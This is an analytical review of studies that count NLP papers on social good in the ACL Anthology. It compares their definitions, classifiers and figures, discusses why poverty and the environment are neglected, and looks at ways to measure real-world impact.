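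Gonzalez and colleagues compared the number of papers on each goal with two surveys to judge whether researchers work on the right goals. For the first survey, Yang, Zhao and colleagues asked experts in 66 countries how they valued the goals (*Prioritizing sustainable development goals and linking them to ecosystem services*, 2020). There were 360 respondents, according to the 2023 paper, and they usually ranked hunger, poverty and clean water highest.

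The second was the authors' own survey of 80 NLP researchers in August 2021, more than 30% of them professors. They asked which social-good applications the NLP community should consider and matched the free-form answers to the UN goals. Education came up in 22.9% of the answers, physical and mental health in 18.6%, and misinformation in 17.1%.

Gonzalez and colleagues see a strong mismatch between the experts' ranking and the papers, since NLP researchers write mostly about health, peace and education and hardly at all about poverty or climate. The mismatch is real, but Yang and colleagues asked the experts how much each goal matters without asking what language software could do about it, so a goal could rank high even if it offers little for NLP to do.

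The authors largely accept this. They say that NLP can help with only part of each goal and that they want to avoid "technological solutionism", the belief that every social problem has a technical fix. They see room for useful work in the gap between what NLP researchers do now and what NLP could do for a goal. They illustrate this gap with a diagram but do not estimate its size for any goal. For poverty, they suggest extracting information from government documents to track spending on aid programmes, and translating material about those programmes for people who don't speak English. NLP researchers therefore have some useful work to do on poverty, but it's hard to say how many papers it would justify.

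### Why researchers neglect poverty

In 2021, Jin and colleagues blamed "value misalignment", arguing that funding agencies and other backers shape what researchers study and have different priorities from the UN. The 2023 paper lists more possible causes. Researchers may lack datasets, benchmarks or expertise for these topics. Funders may prefer other topics, such as healthcare, and papers on fashionable topics may be easier to publish and attract more citations.

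Neither paper tests these explanations. Gonzalez and colleagues did extract the names of supporting organisations from the acknowledgements of social-good papers, but they would also have needed to know who funded other papers to test the effect of funding.

In their survey, NLP researchers could name any application they liked, without needing a grant or dataset for it, and the most common answers were still education, health and misinformation. Mihalcea and Jin do not discuss it, but this result suggests that money is not the whole explanation and that many NLP researchers don't think of poverty as a problem for their field. However, respondents may also have named applications they had already seen.

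*NLP for Social Good* gives some independent support for the claim that data is scarce. People rarely reveal their income in text, it says, so most studies have to rely on stand-ins such as education, employment or average income. These may not reflect actual poverty, and they differ from study to study. A doctoral student who chooses to work on poverty may have to spend the first year building a dataset, while datasets already exist for medical records and hate speech.

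### How the rules affect the count

The hand count's 15.6% and the classifier's 19.0% for 2020 measure different things. The first figure covers long papers at a single conference, and the second covers the whole archive. The rules also differ. Interpretability was the largest social-good topic in the 2021 paper, which lists it among the main topics at Stage 2. The 2023 rules exclude Stage 2, so most interpretability papers would drop out of the count.

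The clearest reversal is on translation for low-resource languages. In 2021, Jin and colleagues said that it contributes directly to equality and education. In 2023, the guidelines excluded it as "a bit too indirect", with the caveat that its value depends on the language community. Both views are defensible, since a translation system for Haitian Creole can help earthquake victims talk to rescuers, but a paper that raises a test score for a rarely studied language may not help its speakers.

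The rules mostly exclude machine translation, but it is the most common task among the papers that the 2023 system selected. It appears in 6.30% of them, ahead of classification at 4.06% and toxicity detection at 3.32%. The authors do not explain this discrepancy.

Some of these papers surely belong. The rules exclude general translation systems but allow translation for a social purpose, and the authors' examples include a system for agricultural market reports (hunger) and work on gender bias in translation (gender equality). The classifier may also have let in papers on low-resource languages because their abstracts mention communities and access. It probably produced more than 2,000 false positives, and 6.30% is only about 630 papers, so many of them could be errors of this kind. InstructGPT may also have answered "machine translation" for papers that only mention it. Reading a random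 hundred of the 630 papers would show which of these explanations matters most.

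## What later studies found and whether paper counts measure impact

Other researchers have also counted social-good papers in the ACL Anthology, and their estimates range from under 10% to more than 75%. Most of the variation seems to come from how they defined social good and how they labelled papers. Even a perfect count would measure only what researchers write about. A few studies have tried to find out what happens after publication.

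### The 2023 classifier outside the Anthology

Gonzalez and colleagues looked only at the Anthology, so they missed papers by doctors, economists and teachers who use language software and publish in journals in their own fields. LeFevre and colleagues ran the 2023 classifier on 309,208 papers from a much wider collection. They sorted the venues into ACL, "ACL-adjacent" (other events whose papers the Anthology hosts) and external. They counted a paper as the work of ACL authors if at least one author had published three or more papers at ACL venues, the same number the ACL requires of its reviewers.

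The classifier labels 17.4% of the papers in the Anthology since 2020 as being about social good, close to the 19.0% that Gonzalez and colleagues reported for 2020 alone. The share is roughly three times as high among papers that ACL authors publish in external venues. Less than 5% of all social-good papers since 2020, inside and outside the field, appeared in ACL or adjacent venues.

A classifier trained on ACL papers could easily fail on medical journals, so three of the study's authors hand-labelled 200 papers that ACL authors had published in non-ACL venues. The classifier flagged 69 papers as social good and was right about 49 of them, a precision of 71.0%. It missed 25 of the 74 social-good papers, a recall of 66.2%. Both figures are lower than on ACL papers, but the 20 false positives nearly offset the 25 misses, so the classifier's count of 69 is still close to the true total of 74.

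The hand labels alone also support the threefold gap. The annotators judged 37% of the 200 papers to be about social good, while the 2023 annotators, using the same rules, had found 11.8% in the Anthology. The ratio is about 3.1, though with only 200 papers it could be from 2.6 to 3.7. The two samples cover different years, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

The 5% figure is less reliable. About 72% of the collection consists of external papers by people who are not ACL authors, and the hand check included none of these. It is also unclear how many of them are about language, because LeFevre and colleagues kept a paper if OpenAlex, a database of research publications, had tagged it with any of seven concepts, including "machine learning". Their example of an external social-good paper is a study of medical AI for radiology and dermatology, which sounds more like image analysis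 than NLP. A stricter filter would probably raise the ACL's share. But it would have to remove about 95% of the external social-good papers before ACL and adjacent venues had half of the total, so most of this work probably does happen elsewhere.

Only 10% of the papers that ACL authors published in other computer science venues were about social good, much as in ACL venues. Among NLP papers in the social sciences, the share about social good was 55.2%, and in health and medicine it was 52.4%. The gap therefore seems to lie between computer science and the fields that apply it, and is not necessarily a failing of the ACL. A researcher who builds a tool for reading hospital notes has good reason to publish where doctors will see it.

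Prestige may also affect where social-good papers are published. LeFevre and colleagues compared venues by their h5-index, which measures how often people cite a venue's recent articles. In engineering and computer science, social-good papers appeared in venues with an h5-index about 24 points lower, on average, than other NLP papers did. In the social sciences, they appeared in venues about 19 points higher. LeFevre and colleagues do not know whether ACL authors prefer to publish social-good work elsewhere or do so after an ACL conference rejects it.

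None of this tests the 2023 definition of social good. LeFevre and colleagues gave their annotators the 2023 instructions word for word, so the people checking the classifier followed the same rules as those who had trained it. Both groups left out translation for low-resource languages, for example. Their agreement shows that the rules work tolerably well on papers from other fields, but not that the rules pick out research that does good. LeFevre and colleagues say that another definition could substantially change their results.

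### Where the figure of 76.5% comes from

*NLP for Social Good*, the 2026 survey that Mihalcea and Jin co-wrote, used a different definition and reached a very different total. The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to label 47,078 Anthology papers from 2019 to 2024 from their titles and abstracts, at a cost of about $12. The model assigned 36,030 papers (76.5%) to at least one of nine social domains.

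The survey gives this figure only in an appendix, but Tharindu Ranasinghe of Lancaster University repeated it in *Natural language processing for social good* (2026), the first instalment of a column for a Cambridge University Press journal. Ranasinghe treats the labelled papers as social-good research and gives approximate totals for each domain.

| Domain | Papers | Share of the 47,078 |
|---|---|---|
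| Inclusion and inequalities | 19,000 | 40% |
| AI harms | 15,000 | 32% |
| Education | 13,700 | 29% |
| Healthcare | 5,400 | 11% |
| Digital violence | 4,800 | 10% |
| Misinformation | 4,200 | 9% |
| Peacebuilding | 1,100 | 2% |
| Poverty | 1,000 | 2% |
| Environmental protection | 380 | 0.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the model could assign a paper to several domains. It assigned each paper it labelled to 1.82 domains on average.

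The instructions explain much of the difference between 76.5% and 17.4%. Both figures describe roughly the same period of the same archive, so the years covered cannot explain it. The 2023 annotators asked whether a paper directly addressed a social problem, and they excluded general methods. The survey team told GPT-4.1 mini to "select all domains that are relevant" and gave it a one-sentence description of each. The description of AI harms mentions transparency, accountability and fairness, which would cover much of the research on interpretability. Inclusion covers accessibility and "marginalized voices", so it probably included many papers on low-resource languages.

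The six smaller domains, from healthcare down, have about 16,900 labels between them, so they can account for at most that many papers. At least 19,000 of the 36,030 papers must therefore have qualified only through the broadest domains, which are inclusion, AI harms and education. That is about 41% of all the papers the model processed.

The definition probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because some of the labels are hard to believe. Nearly three in ten NLP papers were labeled as being about education, whereas the 2023 annotators found that only 11.8% addressed any of the UN goals. Some of the difference may come from papers that use textbook questions only to test a general-purpose model, which the 2023 rules exclude.

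The figure for poverty looks even less plausible. GPT-4.1 mini labelled about 1,000 papers as relevant to poverty, but a 2024 literature review cited in the survey found only 20 NLP papers dealing with socio-economic status in any way. The review is unlikely to have missed 49 out of every 50 relevant papers.

Mihalcea, Jin and their co-authors edited the domain descriptions themselves but report no human check of the labels, so nobody can say how much of the 76.5% comes from a generous definition and how much from mistakes. Two people could find out in a few days by labelling 200 of the papers under the survey's definition, as LeFevre and colleagues did for theirs. Until someone does this, the figure is best understood as the share of papers that a language model can connect to a social theme, not the share that addresses social problems.

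### What the counts agree on

Fortuna, Pérez-Mayos and colleagues (2021) reported a smaller count in *Cartography of Natural Language Processing for Social Good (NLP4SG)*. They downloaded about 50,000 articles from the Anthology, wrote a working definition of social good, and selected articles using keywords drawn from earlier literature. According to Ranasinghe, fewer than 10% qualified. Keyword searches tend to miss papers that use other words. For instance, Fortuna and colleagues mention software that simplifies text for people with dyslexia, but a paper on such software might discuss only sentence length and vocabulary.

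| Count | Papers | Method | Social-good share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 570 from ACL 2020 | One annotator | 15.6% |
| Fortuna and colleagues | About 50,000 | Keywords | Under 10% |
| Gonzalez and colleagues, sample | 5,000 | Two annotators | 11.8% |
| Gonzalez and colleagues, archive | 76,229 | Trained classifier | 13.07% |
| LeFevre and colleagues | Anthology since 2020 | Same classifier | 17.4% |
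| *NLP for Social Good* | 47,078 from 2019–2024 | GPT-4.1 mini | 76.5% |

Despite these differences, the counts consistently show that NLP researchers publish little on poverty and the environment. Gonzalez and colleagues found no papers on poverty in their sample and very few on climate. Ranasinghe reports that environmental sustainability was among the areas that Fortuna and colleagues found largely neglected. In the 2026 survey, poverty and environmental protection have the fewest papers of the nine domains, even though the model assigned labels very liberally. If it assigned too many, the true numbers are even lower.

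Social-good research outside the ACL may also concentrate on a few goals. LeFevre and colleagues had GPT-4o assign each social-good paper to a single UN goal. Among papers from outside the ACL, 46.5% were about health and 25.1% about education, which leaves less than 30% for the other fifteen goals combined.

The shortage of work on peacebuilding is less certain. Peace was one of the three largest goals in the 2023 count, but peacebuilding is one of the three smallest domains in the 2026 survey. The main reason is that Gonzalez and colleagues put online toxicity and misinformation under the peace goal, while the survey has a separate domain for each. Peacebuilding could therefore appear neglected even if no researchers had changed topic.

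There is also some evidence that researchers who study poverty with AI prefer data other than text. When the survey team searched for work on detecting poverty, they found mostly studies of satellite images and of audience estimates from advertising platforms. They cite a 2022 review of 22 papers on AI for detecting poverty, only one of which used NLP. A preference for other data makes sense if images of a village's roofs and roads reveal more about its income than its residents' posts do. The same reasoning applies less to other uses, such as helping people apply for benefits, where language is the obstacle.

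### What happens after publication

Suppose that 100 papers on hate speech each raise a test score slightly, but no website uses the results. Another paper improves translation in general, and an app that refugees rely on every day adopts its method. A count of social-good papers by topic would include all 100 hate speech papers but not the translation paper. *NLP for Social Good* concedes that its assumption that positive impact closely matches the UN goals "might not be true", because a tool can do good without an explicit link to those goals. Gonzalez and colleagues also acknowledged in 2023 that data on downstream impact are needed.

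The direct way to get such data is an impact evaluation, a study of what changes in the world when people use a system. Ehud Reiter of the University of Aberdeen, a specialist in software that generates text, has argued for more of these evaluations. In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) lists several suitable methods, including randomised trials, comparisons of two versions on live users, and measurements before and after a system is introduced.

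One of his examples shows why a test score is a poor substitute. In a study of health advice, language models did well when researchers described the case to them directly and when another model played the patient. They did much worse with real people, who often explained their problem in a confused way. A paper that reported only the first two results would still count as a contribution to the UN's health goal.

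In *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, a 2025 survey of the ACL Anthology, Reiter estimated that perhaps 0.1% of the Anthology's papers contain an impact evaluation. If about 13% of papers are about social good, fewer than one in a hundred of those can include an impact evaluation, even if every such evaluation in the Anthology concerns a social problem. Reiter partly blames weak evaluation on the field's culture, in which researchers feel pressure to publish many papers and reviewers often take little interest in whether an evaluation is sound.

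*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of 421 studies of software that analyses student evaluations of teaching, found somewhat more contact with users. Of these studies, 49 (11.6%) got as far as evaluation by an intended user, and 17 (4.0%) reached the top of the review's six-level scale. User evaluation is an easier test than Reiter's, since a lecturer may find a summary of comments useful and still teach no better.

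Citations outside academia are much easier to collect. Zhang compared citations in patents, media and policy documents across 25 NLP topics. The topics cited most in patents are not the ones cited most in policy documents, and the correlation between the two kinds of citation is slightly negative, at −0.14. A ranking of topics by "impact on society" would therefore depend heavily on whether it counted patent or policy citations. There are also so few policy citations that at most about 6% of the papers can have received one.

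Such citations may partly reflect academic fame. Of the papers cited in all three kinds of source, 72% were also among the 1% most cited by other researchers. Zhang cannot tell whether the public follows researchers' preferences or the other way round, and some of the records lack dates that would help settle this.

Jin's doctoral thesis includes CausalCite, a method for estimating how much one paper influenced a later one. It uses papers on similar subjects that did not build on the earlier paper to predict how many citations the later paper would have received without it. The difference between that prediction and the actual count is the earlier paper's estimated influence. This improves on counting citations, which gives a passing mention the same weight as a reference to work the later paper depended on. It also resembles the "contribution" term in the 2021 paper's Equation 2, which depends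 on what would have happened without a given technology. But CausalCite still measures influence in citations, so even a perfect estimate would not show whether anyone outside research was better off.

AI agents may make it easier to gather evidence of wider effects. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that searches databases and the web for effects of clinical researchers' work, such as a treatment guideline or a new law. It produced 507 findings about 10 researchers, including routine facts about their careers and grants. Two staff members checked the findings independently, and both accepted or corrected 81.7% of them. The check took each of them a median of 14 minutes per researcher, compared with an estimated 15 hours to compile a record by hand.

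The agent was less reliable on the harder questions about community and policy benefits. Only about 65% of those findings passed, partly because it presented ordinary activities, such as treating patients, as benefits of research. NLP researchers could probably build something similar for the papers that Gonzalez and colleagues identified, and it would be far more informative than another count by topic. They would need to change the design to cover harm, because the agent sorts its findings only into 22 types of benefit. A record of a benefit also does not prove that the research caused it, so trials and other comparisons would still be necessary.

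### Workshops and conference tracks

Researchers who work on social good now have more places to publish. Jin helped organise the first Workshop on NLP for Positive Impact in August 2021 and co-edited its proceedings, which include the paper by Fortuna and colleagues. The workshop had run five times by 2026. *Report on the 3rd Symposium on NLP for Social Good (NSG 2025)* (Sen, Saha and Bollegala, 2026) describes the third meeting of a separate series, held in 2025. That year EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, included "NLP for Social Good" in its call for papers, as part of what had been the computational social science track. LeFevre and colleagues say no major NLP conference had done so before.

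The two papers by Mihalcea, Jin and their colleagues influenced later research. LeFevre and colleagues reused the 2023 classifier, and the 2026 survey team says PaperAnalyzer inspired its method. There is no comparable evidence that either paper led to the workshops or the new track. The first workshop took place in 2021, the year the first paper appeared, so both probably grew out of existing interest.

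A social-good track makes it easier to publish on a neglected topic, but its reviewers can still accept a higher test score as the main result. Ranasinghe's column is closer to what Reiter wants. In it, Ranasinghe particularly invites both work on neglected areas such as poverty and peacebuilding and reports on systems in actual use rather than benchmark improvements.
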